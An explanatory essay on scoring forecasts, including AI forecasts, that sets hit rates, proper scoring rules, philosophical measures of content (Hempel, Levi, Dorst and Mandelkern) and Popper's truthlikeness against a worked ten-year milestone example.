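# Scoring AI forecasts: how to weigh informativeness against accuracy

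## Why counting correct forecasts rewards vagueness

Forecast scoring rates how good a forecast was with a number once the outcome is known. The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true. A forecaster can raise it by claiming less. "Within ten years" is more likely to come true than "in 2029", but it is less useful to someone planning for the event. Anyone scoring forecasts therefore has to decide how much credit to give a precise claim, given its greater risk of being wrong. Meteorologists have argued about this since the 1880s, and the same problem now affects forecasts in artificial intelligence (AI).

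"AI forecast" has two meanings, one of which is a forecast about AI. In November 2026, for instance, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

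"AI forecast" can also mean a forecast that an AI system makes, on any subject. For his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with a very strong record gave 5–10%. The two meanings can overlap, as when Alexander asked both systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI down and got 1% and 2.2%.

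AI forecasts are now good enough that the choice of score matters. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance.

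### The forms a forecast takes

A forecast can be a single value, such as one figure for the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of how well language models forecast numbers, includes a question about this shortfall, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces.

An interval gives a lower and an upper bound instead, ideally with the probability that the truth lies between them. Qin and Andriushchenko mostly ask for 90% intervals. Public figures tend to leave the probability out. For example, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI 2027* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all predicted artificial general intelligence "within the next 5 years", which is an interval with no stated probability. A set is looser still. It lists possible answers that need not be adjacent, such as the two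 candidates out of five who might win an election.

A probability assigns a number to one yes-or-no event, like the 7% for respiratory infections. A full distribution divides 100% among all the possible answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus collects distributions over dates and shows readers a summary made up of a point and an interval, which contains less information than the full distribution. In July 2026, its summary for the first "weakly general" AI system was 3 September 2027, with a range from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

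Finally, a forecast can be a written scenario, such as *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. Its writers found claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and chose to be concrete, while accepting that their story was one of many possible futures. The whole story comes true only if every detail does, so each added detail makes that less likely. The writers thought 2027, the year in the title, was the most likely one, but their median dates (the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late) were somewhat later.

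### A ten-year example

An invented case makes it possible to compare these forms. Suppose that some AI milestone is certain to arrive in one of the ten years from 2027 to 2036. Those ten years are the outcome space, the list of mutually exclusive answers the question can have. A forecaster has studied the matter and holds these beliefs:

| Year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 |
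|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

She could report the whole row. Often, though, an editor or a minister wants one phrase, and then she has to choose a grain, meaning how coarse or fine her answer is. Five possible reports are:

| Report | Years ruled out | Her probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| "2029" | 9 | 30% |
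| "2028 to 2030" | 7 | 70% |
| "2028 to 2031" | 6 | 82% |
| "2028 to 2032" | 5 | 88% |
| "2027 to 2036" | 0 | 100% |

The middle column is a crude measure of informativeness, which is how much of the outcome space a forecast rules out or makes unlikely. Less informative forecasts are more likely to be right.

### What a hit rate rewards

If she gets one point for each true report, then over a hundred unrelated questions like this one she can expect 30 points from single years, 70 from three-year ranges, 88 from five-year ranges and 100 from "2027 to 2036". Widening a range never loses her a point, and it gains her one whenever the outcome falls in the part she added. Her best policy is therefore to answer with the full range given in the question, which is of no use to the reader. This is gaming, because she improves her score without making her report more useful.

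A real case of the same kind is well over a century old. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the counts:

| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time without studying the weather. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* still makes the same comparison. Unlike a ten-year range, "no tornado" is a definite claim, but it rules out only a rare event, so a reader who knows that tornadoes are rare learns almost nothing from it. Finley was right less often, but his forecasts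 were far more useful because they gave warning of 28 of the 51 tornadoes.

Gilbert proposed a replacement that subtracted the hits a random guesser would get, which gave Finley a score of 0.216 out of a possible 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which Finley had raised a false alarm from the share of tornadoes he had forecast, which gave 0.523. Both formulas give zero to someone who always answers "no tornado". Counting correct forecasts was therefore easy to improve on, but the two replacements gave Finley very different scores for the same forecasts.

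Intervals have their own version of the hit rate, called coverage: the share of stated intervals or sets that contained the outcome. A model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" has perfect coverage, as Qin and Andriushchenko note. Asking for exactly 90% coverage closes off that trick but leaves a similar one open. A forecaster can give an infinite interval nine times and an absurd one the tenth time, and she will land on 90% having told nobody anything. (The models they tested did not do this. Their intervals tended to be too narrow.)

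### What narrowness alone rewards

Scoring forecasts only by how narrow they are fails at least as badly as counting correct ones, even though it discourages vagueness. The forecaster thinks 2029 is fifteen times as likely as 2036, but she would get the same score for either answer, or for a year chosen at random, because each is a single year.

Adding accuracy to the formula does not always help. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, examine a criterion that statisticians have used to choose between models. It penalizes a forecast distribution for the squared distance between its mean and the outcome, and also for its variance, a measure of spread, so it rewards both accuracy and sharpness. They show that a forecaster gets the best expected score by hiding her uncertainty and reporting her mean as if it were certain.

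In the ten-year example, the forecaster's beliefs have a mean of 2029.78 and a variance of about 3.49. If she reports them honestly, her expected penalty is 3.49 for error plus 3.49 for spread, or about 7.0. If she reports "2030, certain", the penalty for spread disappears and the expected penalty for error barely rises, so the total is about 3.5. She can therefore halve her expected penalty by claiming to be certain of a year to which she gives a 20% chance.

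### Calibration and sharpness

Statisticians distinguish calibration from sharpness, but the hit rate does not. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% probability should occur. Sharpness is how concentrated a probability forecast is, or how narrow an interval is. Sharpness can be measured from the forecasts alone, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe the aim as "the sharper the better, subject to calibration".

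Calibration alone is not enough, and a simulation of theirs shows why. On each of 10,000 occasions the computer drew a number for the current state of the atmosphere and then drew the weather from a bell curve centred on that number. One imaginary forecaster knew the current state and gave exactly the right curve every time. Another ignored it and always gave the long-run climate, a curve with twice the variance. Both passed the standard calibration check, which looks at whether outcomes fall evenly across the forecast distributions. The second forecaster's probabilities were perfectly respectable, and she never once said anything about the day in question. (Two forecasters with built-in errors passed the check as well, which is a further reason not to lean on it.)

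### Scores under which honesty pays

When forecasters give probabilities, marking each forecast only as right or wrong discards information about their confidence. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, compares two people who are correct equally often. One is correct more often when confident than when unsure, while the other's confidence is unrelated to whether they are correct. The first is the better forecaster, but counting correct answers gives both the same score.

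A scoring rule is a function that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The natural first attempt, which rewards exaggeration, is to use the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example of whether a fair die will land on six. The true chance is about 17%, but reporting 17% scores 0.72 on average, while reporting 5% scores 0.80.

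A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Let S(P, Q) be the score that a forecaster with belief Q expects from reporting P, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

Two strictly proper rules account for most of the scoring of yes-or-no questions. Let p be the probability reported for "yes".

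- The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared error: (1 − p)² if the answer is yes and p² if it is no. Lower is better. (Some writers add up the errors on both answers, which doubles the figure, or put a minus sign in front.)
- The logarithmic score, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer: ln p for yes, ln(1 − p) for no. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0.

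Suppose the question is whether the milestone will arrive between 2028 and 2030. The forecaster believes 70%. Her expected results under four rules depend on what she reports:

| She reports | Right or wrong | Probability given to the outcome | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
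| 90% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The Brier column can be checked by hand. If the forecaster honestly reports 70%, her penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 with probability 0.7 and 0.7² = 0.49 with probability 0.3, for an expected penalty of 0.21. If she reports 90%, her penalty is 0.01 with probability 0.7 and 0.81 with probability 0.3, for an expected penalty of 0.25. In general, if her belief is q and she reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes.

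The "right or wrong" column is the hit rate again, which credits the forecaster when the answer she called more likely occurs. Gneiting and Raftery classify it as proper but not strictly proper. She can't improve her expected score by misreporting her probability, but she gets the same score for saying 51% as for saying 99%. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper and differ mainly in how much they penalize extreme errors. The worst possible Brier penalty is 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit. Metaculus calculates that, under the logarithmic score, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains the forecaster 0.009 if she is right and loses her 2.3 if she is wrong.

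### What properness leaves open

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on a question someone else has set, but it does not stop a forecaster from choosing an easy question. If she turns each of the five reports into a yes-or-no claim and attaches her honest probability, her expected Brier penalties are 0.21 for "2029", 0.21 for "2028 to 2030", 0.15 for "2028 to 2031", 0.11 for "2028 to 2032" and 0 for "2027 to 2036". The empty claim again scores best, even though the rule is strictly proper. Alexander makes the same point about bare hit rates, saying that getting 100% on questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow is no achievement. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly treat scores as directly comparable only when forecasters have faced exactly the same set of situations.

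Much of the difficulty would go away if everyone gave a full probability distribution on the same question. But many published forecasts about AI are only phrases such as "2028 to 2032", with a level of precision the writer chose, and a reader cannot tell whether the forecaster had a more precise view and withheld it. Readers will also disagree about which of the five reports deserves the most credit, because they need different information. Someone who wants to know whether a project ending in December 2027 will finish before the milestone needs only "2028 to 2032", and "2029" would add nothing for them but a higher chance of error. Someone whose project ends in December 2030 needs "2028 to 2030", because the wider range leaves their question open. The forecaster wants to be right, and whoever scores the forecast has to decide how much extra risk of error a narrower range justifies before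 knowing who will read it. Philosophers have approached this trade-off by measuring how much a claim rules out, and statisticians by penalizing intervals for their width.

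## Theory: rewarding claims for what they rule out

A forecast such as "2028 to 2032" often comes with no probability, but a grader can still check how much it ruled out and, eventually, whether it was true. Philosophers have proposed several formulas for combining the two, mostly to answer other questions, such as when a scientist should accept a hypothesis or what makes a guess reasonable. The formulas also work as scores for forecasts.

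### Measuring what a claim rules out

Karl Popper argued from the 1930s onwards that scientists should not aim for the most probable claims. A forecast of rain on Friday and fine weather on Saturday says more than a forecast of rain on Friday alone, but it is less likely to come true. Because probability tends to fall as a claim says more, anyone who wanted only probable claims would do best to say nothing. Popper equated a claim's content with what it rules out. A claim that rules out a lot can fail in many ways, which makes it easy to test, and he thought that surviving a severe test counts for more than surviving a gentle one.

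Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, turned the idea into numbers. They start from the probability P(h) that a claim h has before anyone gathers evidence, and define two measures:

- content = 1 − P(h)
- information = −log₂ P(h), measured in bits

To get P(h), they list every possible state of a small world, give each state a weight, and add up the weights of the states in which h is true. One of their examples is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, so it has 64 possible results. The statement that the first person is a young man and the second a young woman rules out all but four of them. If all 64 have equal weight, the statement's content is 60/64, or about 0.94, and it carries 4 bits.

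In the ten-year example, equal weights give a claim that covers k years a P(h) of k/10, whatever the forecaster herself believes:

| Report | Years covered | Content | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2029" | 1 | 0.9 | 3.32 |
| "2028 to 2030" | 3 | 0.7 | 1.74 |
| "2028 to 2031" | 4 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
| "2028 to 2032" | 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| "2027 to 2036" | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures put the reports in the same order, but they differ in how claims add up. "By the end of 2031" has a content of 0.5 and "2031 or later" has a content of 0.4. Together they mean "2031", whose content is 0.9, the sum of the two. In bits, the two claims carry 1 and 0.74, while "2031" carries 3.32. Bits work better when claims are independent. Each independent yes-or-no fact with even odds adds one bit, while the content added by successive facts shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that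 people mean at least two different things by "amount of information", and they kept both measures. The scoring rules below all use the simpler one, 1 − k/10.

### Why content cannot be the whole score

If a score counted only content, a contradiction would score highest. "The milestone will first arrive in 2029 and will first arrive in 2031" excludes all ten years, so its content is 1 and its information is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this result and write that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true". They were measuring how much a sentence asserts, regardless of whether it is true.

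A grader can't score claims only by what they rule out and ignore whether they are true. Even if contradictions were banned, every forecast of a single year would tie for first place, including 2036, to which the forecaster gives only 2%. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, points out that caring only about truth fails in the opposite way. Someone who wants only to avoid error should never rule out anything that might be true, and so should never go beyond what she already knows. Levi concludes that an inquirer needs both aims and some rate at which to trade one against the other.

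### Hempel: gain the content or lose it

Carl Hempel proposed a very simple rate of exchange. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, imagines a scientist deciding whether to add a hypothesis to the body of accepted science. If the hypothesis is true, science gains its content, counting only what the hypothesis adds to what scientists already accept. If it is false, science loses the same amount. Leaving the matter open is worth zero. For a claim with content c and probability p, the expected value is therefore

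c × p − c × (1 − p) = c × (2p − 1).

Hempel used this formula to choose between accepting a hypothesis, rejecting it and suspending judgement, but it can also compare reports that differ in precision. "2029" has an expected value of 0.9 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.36, which is worse than saying nothing. "2028 to 2031" scores 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384, slightly more than "2028 to 2032", which scores 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.380. A claim has a positive expected value only if the forecaster thinks it is more likely true than false.

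This was a serious weakness for Hempel's original question. When a scientist is deciding whether to accept a single hypothesis, its content changes only the size of the stakes, so the formula amounts to accepting any hypothesis with a probability above one half. Hempel called this "far too liberal" for pure science, and later added in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction* (Hempel, 1981) that it leads to the lottery paradox. The ten-year example has the same structure. The forecaster gives at least 70% to each of the claims "not in 2027", "not in 2028" and so on through "not in 2036". By Hempel's rule she should accept all ten, but together they rule out every year from 2027 to 2036, and the milestone is certain to arrive in one of those years.

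Allowing only one report per question avoids the paradox but leaves another problem. Suppose a second forecaster knows nothing and gives every year 10%. If she admits this by answering "2027 to 2036", she scores zero. If she picks any seven years at random, her claim has a content of 0.3 and a 70% chance of being true, for an expected score of 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.12. She can therefore expect a positive score on every question by ruling out years for no reason.

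### Levi: truth plus a share of the content

Isaac Levi, who developed his account in the 1960s, adds the two aims together. A claim gets 1 for being true and 0 for being false, plus q times its content in either case. He calls q the index of boldness. It runs from 0, for someone who cares only about avoiding error, to 1. Levi caps q at 1 because he wants no false claim, however specific, to be worth more than a true one.

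If a claim's content is 1 − k/10, its expected score is p + q(1 − k/10). Each year the claim covers raises that score by the forecaster's probability for the year and lowers it by q/10, so the best claim leaves out exactly the years whose probability is below q/10. With q = 1, the cut-off is 10%, so the forecaster keeps 2028 to 2031 and drops the rest. With q = 0.5, the cut-off is 5%, so she also includes 2032, to which she gives 6%, and her best claim is "2028 to 2032".

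The year-by-year test shows how cautious Levi's rule is. Even at full boldness, it keeps every year with at least a 10% chance. The forecaster gives 12% to 2031, so under the rule she cannot answer "2028 to 2030" or "2029" at any permitted value of q.

Levi's rule treats ignorance better than Hempel's does. If every year has a 10% chance and q is below 1, the best answer is the full range. At q = 1, all claims have the same expected score, so narrowing the range at random earns nothing extra. This is easier to see if we subtract 1 from every score. A claim then gets 1 if true or 0 if false, minus the chance it would have of being true if all years were equally likely. Gilbert's correction of Finley's tornado forecasts similarly subtracted the hits a guesser would get by luck.

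The drawback is that false claims keep their credit for content. If the milestone arrives in 2034 and q = 1, "2029" still scores 0.9 while "2028 to 2032" scores 0.5, although both were wrong and the narrower one was no more helpful. A contradiction is certain to be false but has a content of 1, so at q = 1 it scores 1, which is higher than the expected score of 0.02 + 0.9 = 0.92 for "2036". In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) object to Levi's formula because it can rank a contradiction above an ordinary claim that might be true. The objection does not affect which claim ranks first, but it matters to anyone who wants to grade poor forecasts as well as good ones.

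### Dorst and Mandelkern: multiplying truth by informativeness

Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern tried to explain how people guess. In their main example, Latif has been accepted by four law schools, and past students in his position went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and New York University 12%. "Yale" seems a reasonable guess, and so does "Yale or Harvard". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" seems strange, even though it has a 70% chance of being true, which is higher than for either of the other guesses.

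They explain this by supposing that a guesser wants to be right and also wants to exclude alternatives. A false guess is worth nothing, and a true guess is worth J raised to the power of the share of answers it excludes. The expected value is

p × J^(1 − k/n),

where n is the number of possible answers and k is the number the guess covers. J is at least 1 and measures how much the guesser values being informative. At J = 1 a true guess is worth the same however vague it is, while at J = 10 a true and very specific guess is worth almost ten times as much as a true but empty one. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" can never be the best guess, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" excludes just as many schools and is more likely to be true. "Yale" is best when J is above 10.25, and "Yale or Harvard" when J is between 2.80 and 10.25.

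The expected scores for the ten-year example, under all the rules so far, are:

| Report | Hempel | Levi, q = 1 | Levi, q = 0.5 | Dorst and Mandelkern, J = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2029" | −0.36 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 2.38 |
| "2028 to 2030" | 0.28 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 3.51 |
| "2028 to 2031" | 0.384 | 1.42 | 1.12 | 3.26 |
| "2028 to 2032" | 0.380 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 2.78 |
| "2027 to 2036" | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

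The figures are comparable only within a column. They differ partly because the rules score false claims differently. Hempel penalizes the most specific false claim most, Levi gives it the most credit of any false claim, and Dorst and Mandelkern give all false claims zero. They reason that if Latif goes to Stanford, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" both ruled out the right answer, and neither seems the better guess.

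Because this rule doesn't penalize false guesses, it rewards people for guessing without knowing anything. With J = 10 and ten equally likely years, the full range is worth 1.00, but any four years have an expected value of 0.4 × 10^0.6, or about 1.59. Dorst and Mandelkern would not regard this as a fault, since they think it perfectly reasonable to guess "heads" before a fair coin toss. It is a problem for grading forecasts, though, because the reader may take a four-year range as a sign that the forecaster had grounds for it.

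### What sets the weight

Hempel's formula fixes the exchange rate between truth and content, but the other two leave it open. Almost any sensible report can be made the best one by a suitable choice of J:

| Best report | Levi's q | Dorst and Mandelkern's J |
|---|---|---|
| "2027 to 2036" | below 0.2 | below about 1.2 |
| "2027 to 2032" | 0.2 to 0.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| "2028 to 2032" | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
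| "2028 to 2031" | 0.6 to 1 | 2.0 to 4.9 |
| "2028 to 2030" | never | 4.9 to 29 |
| "2028 to 2029" or "2029 to 2030" | never | 29 to 165 |
| "2029" | never | above 165 |

To prefer "2029", the forecaster would have to value a true single year about a hundred times as much as a true "some time in these ten years". That weighting is consistent with the theory, though it sounds extreme. Dorst and Mandelkern prove that, for any question, an answer of every size is best at some value of J, and they treat this as a strength. In a blog post about their paper, they say that people who guess "Yale" and people who guess "Yale, Harvard, or Stanford" weigh the two aims differently, and that neither group is making a mistake.

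They suggest that people tend to choose a J that makes one guess stand out from its rivals. They measure this by dividing the value of a guess by the value of the next best one, at whichever J makes the ratio largest. In the ten-year example, "2029" has a ratio of 1.5, because 2029 is 1.5 times as likely as any other year. "2028 to 2030" comes next at about 1.09. If they are right, a forecaster with these beliefs who had to give a short answer would be drawn to "2029", even though she thinks it has a 70% chance of being false.

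Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, do not use J. They call a guess permissible if no other guess is better on one of probability and specificity without being worse on the other. Economists call the set of such options a Pareto front. This test rules out "2027 to 2029", which has a 54% chance of being true, because "2028 to 2030" is equally specific and has a 70% chance. It does not rank "2028 to 2030" against "2029" or "2028 to 2032". Linnemann and Azhar say that J has no objective value in any particular case. Without a value for J, a grader who knew the forecaster's beliefs could identify some bad choices but could not rank the permissible ones, and a grader who had only the published phrase could do neither.

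Hempel retells an older dispute about whose values should set the weight. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgements, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A firm should demand much stronger evidence that a batch of medicine is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that no single standard can be right even for one hypothesis, since people will use the hypothesis for different purposes. The same tablets might go to a sick child or a sick pet. He thought scientists should report probabilities and let the people who have to act decide whether to accept the hypothesis.

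Jeffrey admitted that scientists don't write this way. Electrodynamics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations without giving a probability. Hempel added that even a scientist who only reported probabilities would have to accept some statements as evidence. He thought neither man was quite right, and proposed a separate kind of value, epistemic utility, for what a claim contributes to knowledge apart from any practical use. He admitted that its definition would have to include simplicity and explanatory power as well as truth and content. Levi leaves even more to the inquirer, since his measure of content can reflect simplicity, explanatory power or, he says, even agreement with a political agenda.

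Jeffrey's argument is the stronger one for forecasts. A forecast of a date has little explanatory power to reward, and its value depends mostly on who needs it. A reader whose project ends in 2027 and one whose project ends in 2030 need different values of q or J. A platform can still pick a value and announce it in advance, but the resulting ranking will partly reflect that choice. The platform can avoid the choice by asking for probabilities, if the forecaster is willing to give them.

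### Changing the list of possible answers

The list of possible answers is easier to overlook than the weight, but it affects the score just as much, because every formula above measures a claim's content by the share of those answers it excludes.

Suppose the person who writes the question adds the years 2037 to 2046, and everyone agrees that the milestone has almost no chance of arriving in them. Nobody's beliefs have changed. But "2027 to 2036" now excludes ten answers out of twenty, so its content rises from 0 to 0.5. Under Hempel's rule the forecaster can expect 0.5 for it, which is more than her best claim could earn before. Alternatively, the question-writer might merge 2033 to 2036 into one answer, "2033 or later", leaving seven answers in all. The forecaster's best report changes as follows:

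| List of answers | Hempel | Levi, q = 1 | Dorst and Mandelkern, J = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | "2028 to 2031" | "2028 to 2031" | "2028 to 2030" |
| Ten near-impossible years added | "2027 to 2032" | "2028 to 2032" | "2028 to 2031" |
| Last four years merged | "2028 to 2031" | "2028 to 2030" | "2028 to 2030" |

Merging can also produce peculiar reports. With seven answers and q = 0.5, Levi's cut-off is one fourteenth, or about 7%. The forecaster should then drop 2032, at 6%, but keep "2033 or later", at 8%, so her best report is "2028 to 2031, or else 2033 or later".

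Splitting every answer into the same number of parts doesn't change a claim's content. If the list contains 120 months instead of ten years, "2029" covers 12 of the 120 and still has a content of 0.9. But if the split is uneven and only 2029 is divided into months, the list has 21 answers and "not in 2029" excludes 12 of them, so its content rises from 0.1 to 0.57. A forecaster who can choose how to divide the question can therefore make almost any safe claim look informative by splitting what it excludes into many pieces and leaving the rest whole.

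Levi's own theory contains a version of the problem. Levi allows an inquirer who has ruled out some answers to treat the rest as a new question and apply the rule again. With q = 1, the forecaster first reaches "2028 to 2031". Among those four years her probabilities become about 24%, 37%, 24% and 15%, while the cut-off rises to 25%, so a second round leaves only 2029. She has gone from a claim with an 82% chance of being true to one with a 30% chance without learning anything. Applying the rule again makes some sense for Levi, who assumes that the inquirer has become certain of the first answer before asking again, but not for a forecaster who still gives 18% to the other years.

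Dorst and Mandelkern defend letting the best guess depend on the question. "Yale" is a good guess about where Latif will go, but "yes" is a bad answer to whether he will go to Yale, since he probably won't. They think this matches how people speak. But it also means the same forecaster can answer "2029" when asked in which year the milestone will arrive, and "no" when asked whether it will arrive in 2029. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) presents this as a conflict between two plausible demands, that a best guess should be the most likely answer and that a person's guesses should agree with each other. This matters for scoring because one of the forecaster's two answers is bound to come true, and if she can choose afterward which question she was answering, she can claim credit for that one.

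### Fixing the list or the reference

The obvious remedy is for someone other than the forecaster to set the list of answers before anyone forecasts, so that nobody can split or merge answers to suit a particular claim. The question-writer's choices still affect the scores, so content on one question is not directly comparable with content on another. But forecasters who are given the same list are subject to the same distortion.

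A fixed list of possible answers is harder to draw up when the outcome has no natural limit. If the question is when some AI system will first exist, there may be no last possible year. Every finite range then covers effectively none of the possible answers, so "2029" and "2027 to 2126" both get a content of 1. Dorst and Mandelkern consider only questions with finitely many answers and note that infinite ones would need a different measure. A grader can impose a final year, but that choice then determines how informative a ten-year range looks.

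The more thorough remedy is to weight the answers by a reference distribution instead of counting them. Levi's formula already allows this, because it defines content as 1 − M(h), where M can be any probability distribution over the answers. He insists that M is in general different from the inquirer's own beliefs. If the forecaster used her own probabilities for M, the rule would never give her a reason to drop a year, because each year's probability would always be at least q times its weight.

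The forecasts of a crowd are one candidate for M. Suppose the crowd in the ten-year example has published these probabilities before the forecaster gives hers:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | Each year from 2033 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 4% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| Crowd | 10% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

Splitting and merging now make no difference, because the crowd's probability for 2029 still totals 25% if the question-writer divides the year into months. Adding absurd years makes almost no difference either, because the crowd gives them almost no probability. A claim also earns little for excluding outcomes the crowd already thought unlikely, which suits a reader who knows the crowd's view.

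But with q = 1, the best report shows where the forecaster thinks the crowd is wrong. She should include the years that she thinks are more likely than the crowd does, so her best report is "2029 to 2032". It leaves out 2028, to which she gives 20%, and includes 2032, to which she gives 6%, so it would mislead a reader who took it as a statement of when she expects the milestone. If she agreed with the crowd about every year, every claim would have the same expected score, however well founded her view was.

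With either remedy, these rules still score a near miss the same as a distant one. If the forecaster says "2029" and the milestone arrives in January 2030, she gets the same score as if it had arrived in 2036.

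## Theory: giving credit for being close to the truth

Philosophers use the word truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, for how close a claim comes to the whole truth about a question, even if the claim is false. Content formulas can't measure it because they don't include how far a forecast missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. "Nine" and "nine billion" are both false and about equally specific, but "nine" is nearly right.

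### Popper's definition and its failure

Popper thought that even the best scientific theories would probably turn out to be false, but he still wanted to call Einstein's theory of gravity a better approximation to the truth than Newton's. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes him as hoping to say such things "with a good conscience".

His definition, from the early 1960s, compares the consequences of each claim. Suppose the milestone in the ten-year example arrives in 2031. The forecast "2030" then has some true consequences, such as "before 2035", and some false ones, such as "in an even-numbered year". Claim A is closer to the truth than claim B if A has every true consequence that B has and no false consequence that B lacks, and their consequences are not exactly the same. This works well for true claims. "2030 to 2032" implies everything that "2028 to 2032"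 implies and more, all of it true, so it is closer.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that the definition can never rank one false claim above another. (Hempel had proved a slightly narrower version in 1970 but did not publish it, according to Oddie's 1986 *Popper on Truthlikeness*.) The proof is short, and two false forecasts, "2030" and "2036", illustrate both halves of it. 2030 is plainly closer to the truth, and both forecasts imply the falsehood "in an even-numbered year".

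1. "2030" implies a truth that "2036" does not, namely "before 2035". Join that truth to the shared falsehood to get "in an even-numbered year before 2035". This is false, and it follows from "2030" but not from "2036". The extra truth has brought an extra falsehood with it.
2. "2036" implies a falsehood that "2030" does not, namely "after 2034". Now take the statement "if the year is even, it is after 2034". Logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its first half is false, and 2031 is odd, so this one is true. It follows from "2036" but not from "2030". By avoiding the falsehood, "2030" has lost a truth.

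*Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the general argument. Let A and B be false statements, and let f be any falsehood that A implies. If A implies a truth a that B does not, then A also implies the falsehood "a and f", which B cannot imply without implying a. If B implies a falsehood g that A does not, then B also implies the truth "if f then g". A cannot imply that truth, because A already implies f, and the two together imply g. So A cannot add a truth to what B implies without also adding a falsehood, or drop one of B's falsehoods without also dropping one of its truths.

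According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper responded that nobody needed a precise definition anyway. He had also been tempted to compare claims by their true consequences alone. That rule does rank false claims, but it ranks a false claim higher the more it asserts. For example, it ranks "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Philosophers call this the child's play objection, because anyone who knows a theory is false could improve its ranking by adding any claim they liked.

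The theorem depends on counting contrived consequences such as "if the year is even, it is after 2034". One group of philosophers therefore counts only relevant consequences, which requires a rule for what is relevant. Another group, starting with Tichý, measures distance from the truth instead of counting consequences.

### Average distance and min-sum

Tichý's example described the weather by three traits: hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. These combine into eight possible worlds, and the distance between two worlds is the number of traits on which they differ. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" is one step from the truth and "cold, dry and still" is three. Some claims leave a trait open and so allow several worlds. Tichý and Graham Oddie define such a claim's distance from the truth as the average distance of those worlds from the truth. "Hot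 and rainy" allows two worlds, at distances 0 and 1, so its distance is 0.5.

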